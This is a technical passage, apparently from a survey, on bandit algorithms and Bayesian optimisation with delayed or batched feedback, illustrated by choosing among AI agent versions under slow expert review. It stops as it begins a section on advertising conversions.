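If the algorithm records a late answer as zero until it arrives, it counts that comparison as a win for B, because zero already means "B was better". Suppose an expert prefers A in 60 of 100 comparisons, and 70% of the answers arrive before the team stops waiting. About 42 wins for A arrive. If the other 58 comparisons all count as wins for B, B appears to be the better version even though the expert usually prefers A.

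With numerical rewards and a linear model, a formula gives the estimated weights, so one can calculate how far a temporary filler value shifts them and correct for it. The preference model has no such formula, so the algorithm has to search for the weights that best fit the answers, and the shift depends on the unknown scores. Wang and colleagues therefore build the correction into the function that the search minimises. Each win for A that arrives in time counts as 1/ρ wins, where ρ is the share of answers that arrive in time. In the example, the 42 wins count as 42 / 0.7 = 60, the correct number.

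The correction is exact only for comparisons whose waiting time is over. A comparison from yesterday has had less time to produce an answer but gets the same weight, 1/ρ, so recent comparisons still lean towards B. The proof allows for this by adding the length of the waiting window, M, to the algorithm's uncertainty margin in every round. Leaving out logarithms and the steepness of the curve, the resulting regret bound is proportional to (M/ρ) × m√T, where m is the number of features, so delay multiplies the bound. With M = 300 and five features, the bound is about 106,000 over 5,000 comparisons, far more than the team could lose. This is only an upper bound, and a better analysis might well replace the multiplication with an added term, as happened for exponential weights.

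Wang and colleagues compared the method with two simpler ones, one that used only the answers that had arrived and one that filled in each pending answer with the model's own prediction. They tested all three on artificial data with 20 arms, and on 29 tasks that involved finding the best of 500 prompts for a language model. The new method had the lowest average regret on both. A prompt's quality was its accuracy on 50 examples, so no expert was involved.

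The method that used only the answers that had arrived did poorly, which is puzzling. If the delay is unrelated to the answer, the answers that arrive are a fair sample, so ignoring the rest should reduce the amount of data without causing bias. A review team should try this simpler method first, particularly because it does not require ρ.

### Which model suits expert review

For a fixed set of agent versions, the stochastic model with pass/fail verdicts is usually the best starting point. The versions do not change between runs, and the adversarial worst case, in which their ranking changes at random every six days, seems unlikely in practice. Guarding against that case greatly reduces performance, as the 29% figure for exponential weights shows.

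Two milder kinds of change are more likely. One affects all versions alike, as when the experts become stricter in the second month. The best version stays the best, but a version that had most of its runs reviewed in the first month will look too good. The team can correct for this by comparing versions within the same week. Because verdicts arrive late, though, a run and its review may fall in different weeks. The team needs both dates, since the mix of tasks depends on the day of the run and the experts' strictness depends on the day of the review.

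The other kind affects a single version, such as when a supplier updates the model behind it without notice. The team can keep sampling every version, as Schlisselberg and colleagues do, but without their thresholds. Giving each of the four worse versions 2% of the runs, or one run a day, loses 400 × 0.1 = 40 successes over the 100 days. That is enough data to detect a 20-percentage-point jump in a version's success rate after about seven weeks, but not a 5-point jump.

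Comparisons are most useful for open-ended tasks, where experts have no shared standard for a pass. However, the expert has to read two runs to give one answer, and cannot start until the slower run has finished. Comparisons can also waste information. If a version that succeeds 60% of the time and one that succeeds 50% of the time attempt the same tasks independently, they will both succeed or both fail in half of the pairs. An expert who must name a winner and sees no other difference will then guess, so the better version wins only 55% of comparisons. Detecting that takes about 780 pairs, twice the 385 runs per version that error-free pass/fail verdicts would need. If the expert may answer "no difference", about 390 pairs are enough.

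## Sending work for review in a few large rounds

Some teams cannot revise their choices every day. An expert panel may meet only three times during a project, or the experts may prefer to review runs in large groups. Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues studied this constraint in *Batched Bandit Problems* (2016), motivated by clinical trials, which treat patients in groups. In an M-batch bandit, the learner divides its T choices into M batches that end after t_1, t_2, …, t_M = T choices. Within a batch, it can use only the results of earlier batches.

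A review campaign with three rounds is a bandit problem with M = 3. The team can change its choices only twice, because the last round's verdicts arrive after all the runs have been used. If success rates stay fixed, three or four rounds can do nearly as well in the worst case as revising after every run, but the rounds have to be very unequal in length.

### Two versions, two rounds

Suppose the team has two versions and two rounds. It splits the first t_1 runs evenly between the versions, then uses the apparent winner for the rest. This explore-then-commit plan can lose successes in two ways.

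The first is exploration. Half of the first round goes to the worse version, for a loss of Δt_1/2. If the gap Δ is close to 1, this loss is proportional to t_1.

The second is picking the wrong version. Perchet and colleagues bound the probability of this by exp(−t_1Δ²/16), so the expected loss is at most TΔ exp(−t_1Δ²/16). This loss is small when the gap is large, because the team will almost certainly notice it, and when the gap is tiny, because the wrong version is nearly as good. The bound peaks in between, at Δ = √(8/t_1), where it is about 1.7 T/√t_1.

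Leaving out constants, the worst-case loss is the larger of t_1 and T/√t_1. A longer first round raises one and lowers the other, so the best choice makes them equal:

t_1 = T/√t_1, which gives t_1 = T^(2/3).

For 5,000 runs, both the length of the first round and the loss are then about 292, again without constants.

The team needs more than two rounds only because it does not know the gap. If it knew the gap, it could end the first round once it had enough verdicts to detect a gap of that size, and rounds after the second would improve the regret by at most a constant factor.

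### Batched successive elimination

Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extended the method to any number of arms. Their algorithm, batched successive elimination (BaSE), works as follows:

1. Fix the endpoints of all the rounds in advance.
2. In every round except the last, divide the runs equally among the surviving versions.
3. At the end of the round, drop each version whose average trails the highest average by at least √(γ ln(TK)/τ), where τ is the number of verdicts on each surviving version and γ is a constant.
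4. In the last round, run only the version with the highest average.

The endpoints depend on the team's goal. The minimax goal is to keep the regret small whatever the gaps are. A version that survives the first t_(m−1) runs probably has a gap of at most about 1/√t_(m−1), leaving out K and logarithms. The team may go on running it until t_m, so round m loses about t_m/√t_(m−1) at most. To make this loss equal to the same number a in every round, the team sets t_1 = a and t_m = a√t_(m−1). The endpoints are then a, a^(3/2), a^(7/4) and so on, up to a^(2 − 2^(1−M)). The last one has to equal T, so

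a = T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M))).

The gap-dependent goal is to keep losses close to those of a fully sequential algorithm with the actual gaps. Such an algorithm drops a version with gap Δ after a number of runs proportional to ln T/Δ². If a round ends just before that point, the team has to keep running the version until the next round ends. When each endpoint is b times the previous one, the team runs the version at most about b times as often as the sequential algorithm would. Reaching T in M rounds requires b = T^(1/M), and the regret bound is proportional to K × T^(1/M) divided by the smallest gap.

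| Rounds | Minimax exponent | Minimax regret, T = 5,000 | Minimax endpoints | Gap-dependent endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2/3 | 292 | 292; 5,000 | 71; 5,000 |
| 3 | 4/7 | 130 | 130; 1,481; 5,000 | 17; 292; 5,000 |
| 4 | 8/15 | 94 | 94; 910; 2,834; 5,000 | 8; 71; 595; 5,000 |
| Fully sequential | 1/2 | 71 | – | – |

The regret figures leave out constants, logarithms and K, so they are useful for comparing the rows but do not predict lost successes.

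### How many rounds are enough

With M rounds, the minimax exponent exceeds 1/2 by 1/(2(2^M − 1)). For 5,000 runs, batching therefore multiplies the regret bound by 4.1 with two rounds, 1.8 with three and 1.3 with four. Each further round roughly halves the logarithm of this factor, so the factor becomes a constant once 2^M is about as large as ln T. This takes M ≈ log₂(ln T) rounds, or about 3 for 5,000 runs, which is why order log log T rounds suffice in the worst case. If the team squared its number of runs, to 25 million, it would need only one more round to keep the same factor.

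The gap-dependent factor, T^(1/M), falls more slowly. It equals e^(ln T/M), so it stays constant only if M grows in proportion to ln T. With 5,000 runs, nine rounds bring it down to 2.6. Squaring the number of runs would double the number of rounds needed to keep the factor at that level.

Gao and colleagues proved that no fixed schedule can do better by more than logarithmic factors. If t_m/√t_(m−1) were well below a in every round, the endpoints would grow too slowly to reach T in M rounds. At least one round must therefore have a ratio near a or higher, which makes it too long relative to the evidence gathered before it. If the gap is about 1/√t_(m−1) for that round, the team cannot reliably detect it from the earlier verdicts and can only guess until the round ends.

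Choosing each round's length after reading the previous verdicts helps little. Gao and colleagues showed that it lowers their worst-case bounds by a factor of at most M², where M is the number of rounds. The team still needs order log log T rounds for the minimax rate and order log T / log log T for the gap-dependent one. The verdicts so far may look the same whether two versions are equal or slightly different, so the team can't use them to decide how long the next round should be. With three rounds, though, M² is 9, so the improvement could still matter in practice. *Batched Kernelized Bandits* (2026) adds a lower bound for adaptively chosen batches in problems where the arms are points in a continuous space.

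Adaptive lengths help when the gaps are very unequal. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues, 2020) fixes the number of runs per surviving version in each round, so a round is shorter when fewer versions survive. This replaces K divided by the smallest gap with the sum of 1/Δ_i, where Δ_i is the gap between version i and the best version. For five versions with success rates of 100%, 80%, 0%, 0% and 0%, the term falls from 25 to 8. In the running example, where the four gaps are equal, it falls only from 50 to 40.

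These results assume fixed success rates. Esfandiari and colleagues proved, by an argument like the one with 300-run blocks above, that a fixed schedule can lose on the order of T/√M when outcomes can change arbitrarily. They get their upper bound by treating each round as a delay of T/M choices. Matching the sequential rate of √(KT) would take about T/K = 1,000 rounds.

### What a few rounds would lose in practice

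Because the bounds leave out so much, it is useful to calculate the losses for the running example directly, with verdicts available at the end of each round. Under the three-round minimax schedule, each version has 26 verdicts after the first round. With γ = 1, the value Gao and colleagues used in their simulations, BaSE then drops only versions that trail by at least 62 percentage points, so the first round can catch little besides a version that hardly ever works.

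After 1,481 runs, each version has 296 verdicts, and the team commits to the one with the highest average. It picks the wrong version about 2.5% of the time. The expected loss is about 118 successes from exploration and 9 from wrong choices, or 127 in total. With two rounds, the team would commit after 292 runs and pick the wrong version about a third of the time, and the total expected loss would be about 183 successes.

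Four rounds are worse than three here. After 910 runs, BaSE requires a difference of 24 points to drop a version, so it usually keeps all five until run 2,834 and loses about 227 successes. If the team had committed after 910 runs, it would have lost about 110. The fourth round improves the guarantee for the worst possible gaps, but when the gap is 10 points and the campaign is this short, the elimination rule is too strict to benefit. Gao and colleagues' proof needs an even stricter rule, with γ of at least 12. A review team should choose a looser rule and test it by simulation.

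Batching did well in larger simulated campaigns. Gao and colleagues tested three arms with average rewards of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 over 50,000 choices, and learning in four batches did almost as well as a UCB algorithm that updated after every choice. Perchet and colleagues tested two arms whose average rewards also differed by 0.1. With Gaussian rewards and between 10,000 and 40,000 choices, learning in five batches did better than UCB2, a variant of UCB that used about 50 batches. Batching may have compared well partly because the UCB algorithms used wide confidence margins.

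Rounds of equal length would be easier to put in a calendar, but the first round would be too long. With three equal rounds, a version that always fails would get 333 runs before the first review, compared with 26 under the minimax schedule.

### Turning a delay into rounds

If the team starts 300 runs at once and waits six days for the verdicts before starting the next 300, it gets the 17 rounds mentioned earlier. Reaching the minimax goal takes only three or four rounds, and reaching the gap-dependent goal takes nine, so the number of rounds is not the main limit.

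Perchet and colleagues' result for equal rounds suggests the same. Their bound adds a term proportional to TΔ/M to the usual regret from learning. If each round is as long as the delay, then M = T/d and TΔ/M becomes dΔ, which is 30 lost successes in the example. This is the additive penalty that Joulani and colleagues found for delay. *The Impact of Batch Learning in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2022) also treats batch size as comparable to delay.

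The conversion assumes that the team can start a whole round at once. This is realistic for test runs. At 14 minutes each, 300 readings take 70 hours, which two experts working six hours a day finish in just under six days. But customer requests may arrive at 50 a day, and the team has to handle them while it waits. The table compares the options for the main decision in the three-round schedule.

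| What the team does during the six-day wait | Runs before committing | Expected lost successes |
|---|---|---|
| No wait (verdicts arrive at once) | 1,481 | 127 |
| Keeps rotating, and commits on the 1,181 verdicts it has | 1,481 | 136 |
| Keeps rotating until all 1,481 verdicts are in | 1,781 | 151 |
| Stops all runs for six days | 1,481 | 127, plus 300 runs not made |

Stopping seems to have low regret only because regret excludes the skipped runs. If those 300 requests go elsewhere, the team loses the 180 successes that the best version would have had. Rotating through all five versions would lose only 24 of them. Since runs succeed 52% of the time on average, stopping makes sense only if the requests can wait or if a failure does more harm than a success does good.

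The claim that rounds are not the main limit therefore holds, provided that the team keeps several versions running while it waits. If it gave all 300 runs in a wait to one poor version, it would lose 30 successes. Doing so in all 16 waits would lose 480, more than choosing at random would. With rotation, the wait adds 9 to 24 lost successes to a total of 127, most of which comes from collecting enough noisy verdicts to tell the versions apart, and more frequent revisions would not reduce that noise.

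The delay also limits how short the first round can be. The minimax schedule sets the first decision after 130 runs, but the first verdict arrives only after 300 runs.

Rounds do become scarce when the delay takes up a large part of the campaign. If verdicts took 60 days, the team would have one useful chance to revise, and by then it would have completed 3,000 runs and lost about 240 successes. Perchet and colleagues describe a medical study whose outcome takes six months to measure. Their schedule would finish in 1.5 years, whereas UCB2 could use as many as 56 batches, or 28 years.

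In *Adversarially Batched Online Learning*, Qiao and Wu (2026) studied rounds whose lengths the learner cannot choose, as when an organisation validates human annotations together at irregular intervals. They measure a schedule's difficulty by α, the largest ratio of a round's length to the number of choices made before it (α is also at least the length of the first round). Their algorithm resembles BaSE but merges short rounds and eliminates versions only when the merged round is at least twice as long as the previous one. Its regret is at most about √(αTK), ignoring logarithmic factors.

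This bound is most useful when the rounds keep growing. If each round is as long as all the earlier ones together, the last round takes up half the campaign, so an additive penalty based on the longest round is proportional to T, but α stays the same however long the campaign runs. For equal rounds of 300, the additive bound is better, because the first round alone makes α 300.

### Recent results for tasks that differ

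So far each version has had a single success rate, but one version may be better at spreadsheets and another at websites. In a contextual bandit, the learner receives a description of the task before choosing a version. In a linear contextual bandit, each combination of task and version has d numerical features, and the expected reward is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights. A verdict on one combination therefore also helps estimate the expected reward of other combinations with similar features.

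*Optimal Batched Linear Bandits* (Ren, Jin and Xu, 2024) studies a fixed set of arms with features and proves that three batches are necessary and sufficient for the best possible regret as T goes to infinity. This is compatible with the need for order log T rounds because the three-batch result holds the gaps fixed while T grows. A small first batch is then enough to estimate the gaps, the second collects as many results as those gaps require, and the third uses the winning arm. For a campaign of given length and unknown gaps, the paper's algorithm uses order log log T batches to achieve the worst-case rate.

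*The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits* (Jiang and Ma, 2025) also finds a penalty for not knowing the gaps, in a setting where rewards vary smoothly with the task but need not follow a linear formula. The difficulty depends on how often two arms are nearly tied. A learner that updates after every result can adapt to this frequency without having it as an input. A learner with a fixed number of batches does worse by a factor that grows as a power of T, even if it chooses the batch lengths as it goes. This penalty disappears, up to logarithmic factors, once the number of batches reaches order log log T. *Few Batches or Little Memory, But Not Both* (2026) proves that an algorithm with little memory needs more batches, but this should not affect a review team, which can easily store all its verdicts.

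The most useful recent result for review teams is in Yu and Oh (2026), *Practical and Optimal Algorithm for Linear Contextual Bandits with Rare Parameter Updates*. Many earlier methods fix a rule at the start of each round and do not update it as tasks arrive. Yu and Oh point out that a team waiting for verdicts can still adjust the rule, because it sees the tasks and its own choices immediately. In a linear model, the uncertainty about a prediction depends on which combinations of task and version the team has tried, not on the results. If version A has had 40 spreadsheet tasks and no website tasks in the current round, the algorithm can send it the next website task before any of the 40 verdicts arrive.

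Their algorithm BLCE uses this information to explore the most uncertain combinations, and it updates its estimated weights only on the order of log log T times. Its worst-case regret is the best possible up to logarithmic factors, and it avoids a computationally heavy design calculation that earlier methods needed. Yu and Oh also give a version for generalised linear models, which is useful because pass/fail verdicts rarely follow a linear formula exactly. This version has near-optimal regret and needs equally few updates.

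## Choosing the next test while earlier results are pending

Choosing among five agent versions is a small problem compared with tuning a single system. Settings such as a time limit or the number of units in each neural network layer can each take hundreds of values. Nobody can test every combination, so the method has to predict how an untested combination will perform from the results of similar ones.

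The tests may also be slow. In battery research they take from a few weeks to months, according to *Combining Multi-Fidelity Modelling and Asynchronous Batch Bayesian Optimization* (Folch, Lee and colleagues, 2022), so laboratories run many at once and have to plan new ones before the old ones finish. On a computer cluster, too, each worker (a machine that runs one test at a time) needs a new setting as soon as it is free, even if other tests are still running.

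### Predicting untested settings

Bayesian optimisation fits a probability model to the results so far, uses the model to score the possible settings, and tests the one with the highest score. The model is usually a Gaussian process (GP), which treats the unknown performance values of all the settings as jointly normal. A function called the kernel gives the covariance between the values at any two settings. The values at similar settings are highly correlated, so testing one setting also provides information about the other. The GP gives a predicted mean and a variance for every setting.

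The UCB score, which is closely related to the one for separate arms, is the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. Another common score, expected improvement, is the average amount by which a setting would beat the best result so far, counting any shortfall as zero. Because most tuning runs are only tests, researchers often measure success by simple regret, the gap between the best possible setting and the best one tested.

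Suppose one worker is testing setting A when a second worker becomes free. The GP predicts 0.5 for A, 0.4 for a similar setting B, and 0.2 for an unrelated setting C, each with a variance of 1. The UCB score is the mean plus two standard deviations, so A scores 2.5, B 2.4 and C 2.2. A rule that picks the highest score and doesn't account for the pending test chooses A again. Desautels, Krause and Burdick (2012), in *Parallelizing Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs with Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, point out that such a rule would choose the same setting for every test in a batch of any size. Banning exact repeats helps little, because the rule then chooses B, which is almost the same as A.

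### Lowering the variance before the result arrives

A GP can take a pending test into account because its variances, like those of the linear models in the previous section, depend only on where the tests are, not on their results. For one pending test, the formula is

new variance = old variance − (covariance with the pending setting)² / (variance at the pending setting + noise variance).

If the correlation between A and B is 0.8 and the noise variance is 0.25, B's variance falls to 1 − 0.64/1.25 = 0.488. A's variance falls to 0.2, and C's stays at 1.

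When A's result arrives, it will move the predicted mean for B by 0.64 times the difference between that result and the predicted 0.5. Until then, B's total variance is still 1. Of this, 0.512 is uncertainty about how far A's result will move the prediction. The other 0.488 will remain afterwards, and only this part gives the second worker a reason to explore B.

### Filling in the missing result

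In the simplest remedies, the team enters a made-up result for each pending test, refits the model and chooses the highest-scoring setting. If several workers are free, the team also enters a made-up result for each new choice before making the next one. Real results replace the made-up ones as they arrive.

Ginsbourger, Le Riche and Carraro (2010), in *Kriging is well-suited to parallelize optimization*, developed two versions of this. The "constant liar" enters the same number for every pending test, while the "kriging believer" enters the GP's predicted mean (kriging is another name for GP prediction). On a standard test function, both methods did as well as the best of 2,000 random designs for each batch size up to ten.

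The choice of constant affects where the next test goes. *Efficient Global Optimization (EGO)*, from the software library SMT, describes a version that enters the lowest value seen so far, which is the best result because SMT looks for a minimum. In the example, higher is better. If the best result so far is 1.5, entering it for A also raises the prediction for B, and the second worker is sent to B. Entering a bad result of −1 would instead push the search away from the whole region around A.

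| Treatment of the pending test at A | A | B | C | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 2.50 | 2.40 | 2.20 | A |
| Enter the best result so far, 1.5 | 2.19 | 2.44 | 2.20 | B |
| Enter a bad result, −1 | 0.19 | 0.84 | 2.20 | C |
| Enter the predicted mean, 0.5 | 1.39 | 1.80 | 2.20 | C |

Any single made-up result hides the fact that A might do much better or worse. *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2012) instead averages the score over many simulated results, which later work calls fantasies:

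1. Draw a possible result for each pending test from the GP's predictions.
2. Add these results to the data and score the candidate settings.
3. Repeat with new draws, average the scores, and test the setting with the highest average.

This leaves the predicted mean at the pending settings unchanged on average but lowers the uncertainty around them (Rubin, 2018, *New Heuristics for Parallel and Scalable Bayesian Optimization*).

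For the UCB score, the simulations are unnecessary. Riegler, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Standard Acquisition Is Sufficient for Asynchronous Bayesian Optimization*, proved that averaging the score over every possible result gives exactly the kriging believer's score. The mean moves in proportion to the result, so increases and decreases cancel, and the variance is the same for every result. For example, if A's simulated results are −0.9, 0.5 and 1.9, B scores 0.90, 1.80 and 2.69, which average 1.80.

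Expected improvement does not average out in this way because it counts only gains. Averaged over the same three results, B's expected improvement is 0.031, but the kriging believer gives only 0.017. Most of B's chance of setting a new record comes from the case where A does well, which the kriging believer leaves out. The kriging believer scores C more than two and a half times as high as B, while the average over the three results puts C only slightly ahead.

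### Correcting for overconfidence

Desautels and colleagues built their algorithm, GP-BUCB, on the variance formula. It calculates the means from the results that have arrived and the variances as if every pending test had finished. This alone would give the same choices as the kriging believer with a UCB score, but the confidence intervals would be too narrow given the results the team has so far. GP-BUCB therefore widens them by a factor e^C, where C is an upper limit on the information that the pending tests can provide about the whole function.

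A single pending test in the example provides ½ ln(1 + 1/0.25) ≈ 0.80 units of information, so the factor is √5 ≈ 2.24. This restores A's interval to exactly its original width and makes B's wider than it originally was. B's score rises to 3.52 and C's to 4.67. The correction therefore makes the algorithm explore more.

The bound on regret grows by the same factor, which would be 5^1.5 ≈ 11 with three pending tests of unrelated settings. To limit this factor, Desautels and colleagues begin with a stage that always tests the setting with the largest variance. Since variances do not depend on results, a team can list these tests in advance and run them in parallel. If this stage cut every variance to 0.05, three further pending tests would give a factor of at most 1.3.

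If the first stage is long enough, the regret bound is a constant multiple of the bound for running one test at a time, plus the regret from the first stage. The constant does not depend on the batch size, and for a linear kernel it is about 2.1. The number of pending tests therefore affects only the regret added by the first stage, much as delay adds only a one-off amount of regret for separate arms with fixed success rates.

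The first stage's extra exploration can even help. In one experiment, which used data from rats with spinal cord injuries, the task was to find which of 116 electrode pairs produced the strongest response in a leg muscle. The ordinary GP-UCB algorithm, which chooses one test at a time, settled on the best pair in 18 of 100 runs, while GP-BUCB, using batches of ten, did so in about 40. Desautels and colleagues attribute the difference to the wider search GP-BUCB had to make before its first results came in.

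The variance update also suggests a simple fix for the UCB algorithm, which can give one of the five agent versions up to 300 runs in a row while verdicts are pending. The team can include pending runs in n when it calculates the margin √(2 ln T / n). Starting a run then lowers that version's score, so the algorithm splits the first 300 runs evenly among the five versions.

### Thompson sampling with several workers

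Thompson sampling needs no made-up results. Whenever a worker becomes free, the algorithm draws one complete function from the GP, meaning one plausible account of how every setting performs, and tests the setting where that function is highest. Two workers with the same data will usually get different functions and so test different settings. With the five agent versions, every version is equally likely to have the highest draw until the first verdict arrives, so the first 300 runs divide roughly evenly. (The section on Spotify covers Thompson sampling when outcomes are partly known.)

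Kandasamy, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2017), in *Asynchronous Parallel Bayesian Optimisation via Thompson Sampling*, analysed this method with M workers. They proved that after n completed tests the expected simple regret is at most, up to a constant,

√( ξ_M × log n × Ψ_n / n ).

Here Ψ_n is the most information that n tests could provide about the function. The factor ξ_M depends on how much more information the pending tests could provide, and its square root plays the same role as e^C in GP-BUCB. The bound for a single worker is the same but without ξ_M.

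The first stage that Desautels and colleagues proposed keeps ξ_M below a constant, so n tests spread over M workers are almost as good as n tests in sequence, even though each choice may be made before M − 1 earlier results arrive. Kandasamy and colleagues suspected but did not prove that Thompson sampling doesn't need this stage, and in their experiments they started with random settings instead.

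### Waiting for the slowest worker

Parallel workers can run tests synchronously or asynchronously. In synchronous operation, all M workers start together and wait for the slowest to finish before starting again, so each group of tests is a batch like those in the previous section. In asynchronous operation, each worker starts a new test as soon as it finishes the last one. Synchronous operation provides more complete information for choosing each test, but it leaves the faster workers idle.

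Kandasamy and colleagues compared the two methods by treating the time per test as random and calculating how many tests each completes. If times follow an exponential distribution, the slowest of four workers takes on average 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 ≈ 2.1 times the mean, so asynchronous operation completes 2.1 times as many tests as waiting for all four to finish. With 20 workers, it completes 3.6 times as many. The difference is smaller when times vary less. For four workers and times spread evenly between 4 and 16 minutes, the slowest takes 13.6 minutes on average against a mean of 10, so asynchronous operation completes 1.36 times as many tests.

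The theorem gives both methods the same bound after n completed tests, and the bound shrinks roughly as 1/√n. Asynchronous operation therefore has the better guarantee for a fixed amount of time, because it completes more tests. This analysis assumes that a test's duration does not depend on the setting or its performance. If larger neural networks take longer to test and perform better, the early results will come mostly from the small ones.

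Simulations by Kandasamy and colleagues agreed with the theory. When they compared methods by the number of completed tests on one standard function, a single worker did best and synchronous Thompson sampling did slightly better than asynchronous. They then compared the methods by simulated time on a series of functions. Asynchronous Thompson sampling did best on all but one, where the asynchronous methods did about equally well, and its lead grew with the number of workers. Adding made-up results to asynchronous Thompson sampling made no difference or made it slightly worse.

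They also tuned an image classifier, a six-layer neural network with 16 to 256 units per layer. Each test trained a network on 10,000 images, which took 4 to 16 minutes. Each method had four graphics processors for two hours, and they ran the experiment nine times.

| Method | Tests completed in two hours | Accuracy of the chosen network after full training |
|---|---|---|
| GP-BUCB, synchronous | 56–68 | 74.4% |
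| Thompson sampling, synchronous | 56–68 | 77.2% |
| Random settings, asynchronous | 93–105 | 76.1% |
| Expected improvement, asynchronous | 83–92 | about 80% |
| Thompson sampling, asynchronous | 80–88 | about 80% |

Asynchronous Thompson sampling completed about 1.35 times as many tests as the synchronous version, close to the 1.36 calculated above. The match is partly luck, because the average test must have taken about six minutes rather than ten. Choosing settings at random without waiting did better than synchronous GP-BUCB, which shows how much idle time can hurt performance.

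### Evidence for simpler rules

The expected-improvement rule in that experiment ignored pending tests, yet it did as well as Thompson sampling. Kandasamy and colleagues remarked that the ordinary rules do not keep choosing the same setting when run asynchronously.

Riegler and colleagues extended this observation, arguing that ordinary rules usually don't repeat themselves because a new result arrives just before each choice. When a worker becomes free, the model is refitted with the result it just returned, and the highest score is usually somewhere else. Early in the search, a single result can also change the estimated kernel, which shifts predictions everywhere. Later, choices should lie close together anyway, because the search is closing in on the best setting.

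Asynchronous UCB has a proven bound equivalent to the one for asynchronous Thompson sampling. In experiments with up to 20 workers, ordinary rules for choosing the next test matched or beat the methods designed for pending tests. The experiments covered artificial functions, a planet simulator, a pest-control problem and two machine-learning models. Some of the methods designed for pending tests searched too widely because they lower the score near every pending setting. Thompson sampling made little progress on the functions with the most dimensions.

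De Ath, Everson and Fieldsend (2020), in *Asynchronous ε-Greedy Bayesian Optimisation*, had already reported problems with Thompson sampling. With few settings to tune, its random functions soon become nearly identical, so it explores too little. With many, large regions stay uncertain, and the search is close to random. Their alternative, AEGiS, has three kinds of move:

- With probability 1 − ε, it tests the setting with the best predicted mean.
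- With probability ε/2, it uses Thompson sampling.
- With probability ε/2, it picks at random among settings that offer the best available trade-offs between predicted performance and uncertainty.

AEGiS sets ε to the smaller of 1 and 2/√d, where d is the number of settings to tune. With ten settings, it therefore tests the option it predicts to be best about 37% of the time. With four or fewer, it never does so deliberately, except for one of its first choices.

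De Ath and colleagues compared the methods on 15 artificial functions with 4, 8 and 16 workers. They ran each search 51 times, with 200 tests per search. AEGiS was best or statistically tied for best on 10 of the 15 functions. Thompson sampling did worse than random search on one function. The results on more realistic problems were mixed. Thompson sampling did better than AEGiS at tuning one of three simulated machine-learning models, and methods based on expected improvement were best on a robot task with four settings.

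These findings weaken the case for elaborate corrections in asynchronous tuning, though they do not settle which rule is best. Recent software is also divided. *AP-BMM* (2025), a method for merging language models, keeps a list of pending tests and scores each candidate by what it would add to those tests. The R package *mlr3mbo* (2026) lets each worker run its own search, share results through a database, and use a randomised score. *Work While They Sleep* (2026) uses the waiting time for a more thorough calculation that averages over possible kernels instead of relying on a single estimate.

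Pending runs are harder to ignore in expert review than in these experiments. In the running example, the team chooses its first 300 runs before any verdict arrives, so no new result can make those choices differ. Pass/fail verdicts are also very noisy. Suppose the team's uncertainty about a setting's success rate has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a variance of 0.01. If the setting succeeds about half the time, a verdict has a noise variance of 0.25. One verdict then moves the prediction by only about two points and lowers the variance to 0.0096, so the next choice will often be the same as the last. With the variance update, 25 pending runs of that setting halve the variance, which gradually moves the search to other settings.

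### Choosing labels while other labels are pending

An active learner, which chooses items for an expert to label, has the same problem. Suppose a new type of failure appears in 10% of agent runs, and an automatic judge is less certain about these runs than about any others. If each label arrives 300 runs late, a learner that ignores pending labels will send about 30 of these runs to the expert before the first label comes back. The expert will need seven hours to read them at 14 minutes each, though the first few labels might have been enough.

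Data stream researchers call this delay "verification latency". The survey *Active learning for data streams* (2023) distinguishes null latency (labels arrive immediately), intermediate latency (they arrive after a finite delay) and extreme latency (they never arrive).

The GP's variance update does not carry over directly to an automatic judge that predicts pass or fail, because the judge's uncertainty about a run may depend on the values of nearby labels as well as their number. For example, if the nearby labels are all passes, another pass lowers the uncertainty and a fail raises it. The learner therefore has to guess the pending labels to estimate how they will change the uncertainty.

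*Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments* (Castellani, Schmitt and Hammer, 2022) proposes a method called PRopagate for choosing which items to label while earlier labels are pending. It predicts each pending label by a vote among the three most similar labelled items, giving more weight to recent ones. It then updates the classifier with both the real and predicted labels and checks whether a label for the newest item would still be useful. This is much like the kriging believer, but with a predicted label instead of a predicted mean.

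In the paper's setup, a vote's weight is exp(−0.01 × (time difference)²). If time is counted in items, a neighbour that arrived 100 items before the pending one gets more than a billion times the weight of one that arrived 110 items before it, so the most recent of the three neighbours nearly always decides the label. This makes sense if the correct labels change over time, but a single wrong label can then spread to many pending items.

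Castellani and colleagues tested the method on nine data streams, four artificial and five real, of 1,457 to 18,159 items each. In seven of the streams, they made the relation between features and labels change gradually from the halfway point. The classifier started with 100 items and then learned only from the latest 500. Labels arrived after random delays averaging up to about 300 items, and the share of labels the learner could request ranged from 5% to 100%. They ran each experiment 50 times.

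The experiments compared PRopagate with an earlier method that simulates the pending labels using the current classifier and discards data that will be out of date when the new label arrives. The earlier method needs to know the delay in advance, and a wrong value lowered its accuracy by 0.87% on average. PRopagate does not use the delay, and it was more accurate even when the earlier method had the correct average delay. The difference across all the experiments was statistically significant. On three of the streams, requesting 25% of the labels gave nearly the same accuracy as requesting all of them.

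Longer delays still reduced accuracy for every method. With a 5% budget and a delay of 300 items, a window of 500 items holds about 10 labels that have arrived and 15 that are pending. Guessing the pending labels helps the learner avoid duplicates, but it adds no information about the correct labels.

The delay also made changes in the data harder to detect. A detector based on rises in the classifier's errors worked well only when the learner requested more than a quarter of the labels and the delay was under 200 items. Castellani and colleagues therefore used a detector based on the items' features, which needs no labels. After each alarm, the learner requested labels at four times the usual rate for 143 items and then at half the usual rate for 857, which kept the total the same. This improved accuracy considerably for both methods. The test was favourable, though, because most of the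 streams had a single artificial change that showed up in the features. Such a detector will miss the change if experts become stricter while the runs stay the same.

A review team can also withdraw requests that the expert has not yet opened. If the first three of the 30 similar runs come back with the same verdict, the team can remove most of the other 27 from the queue and leave a few in as a check. The learner then has fewer labels to guess, and the expert has time for more varied runs.

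## Advertising conversions: outcomes that are late, missing or dependent on the result

A shopper who clicks on an advertisement may buy the product that evening, three weeks later or never. Advertisers call the purchase a conversion. The advertiser hears about every purchase, but nobody reports a decision not to buy, so when no purchase has followed a click, the advertiser can't tell whether one still will.

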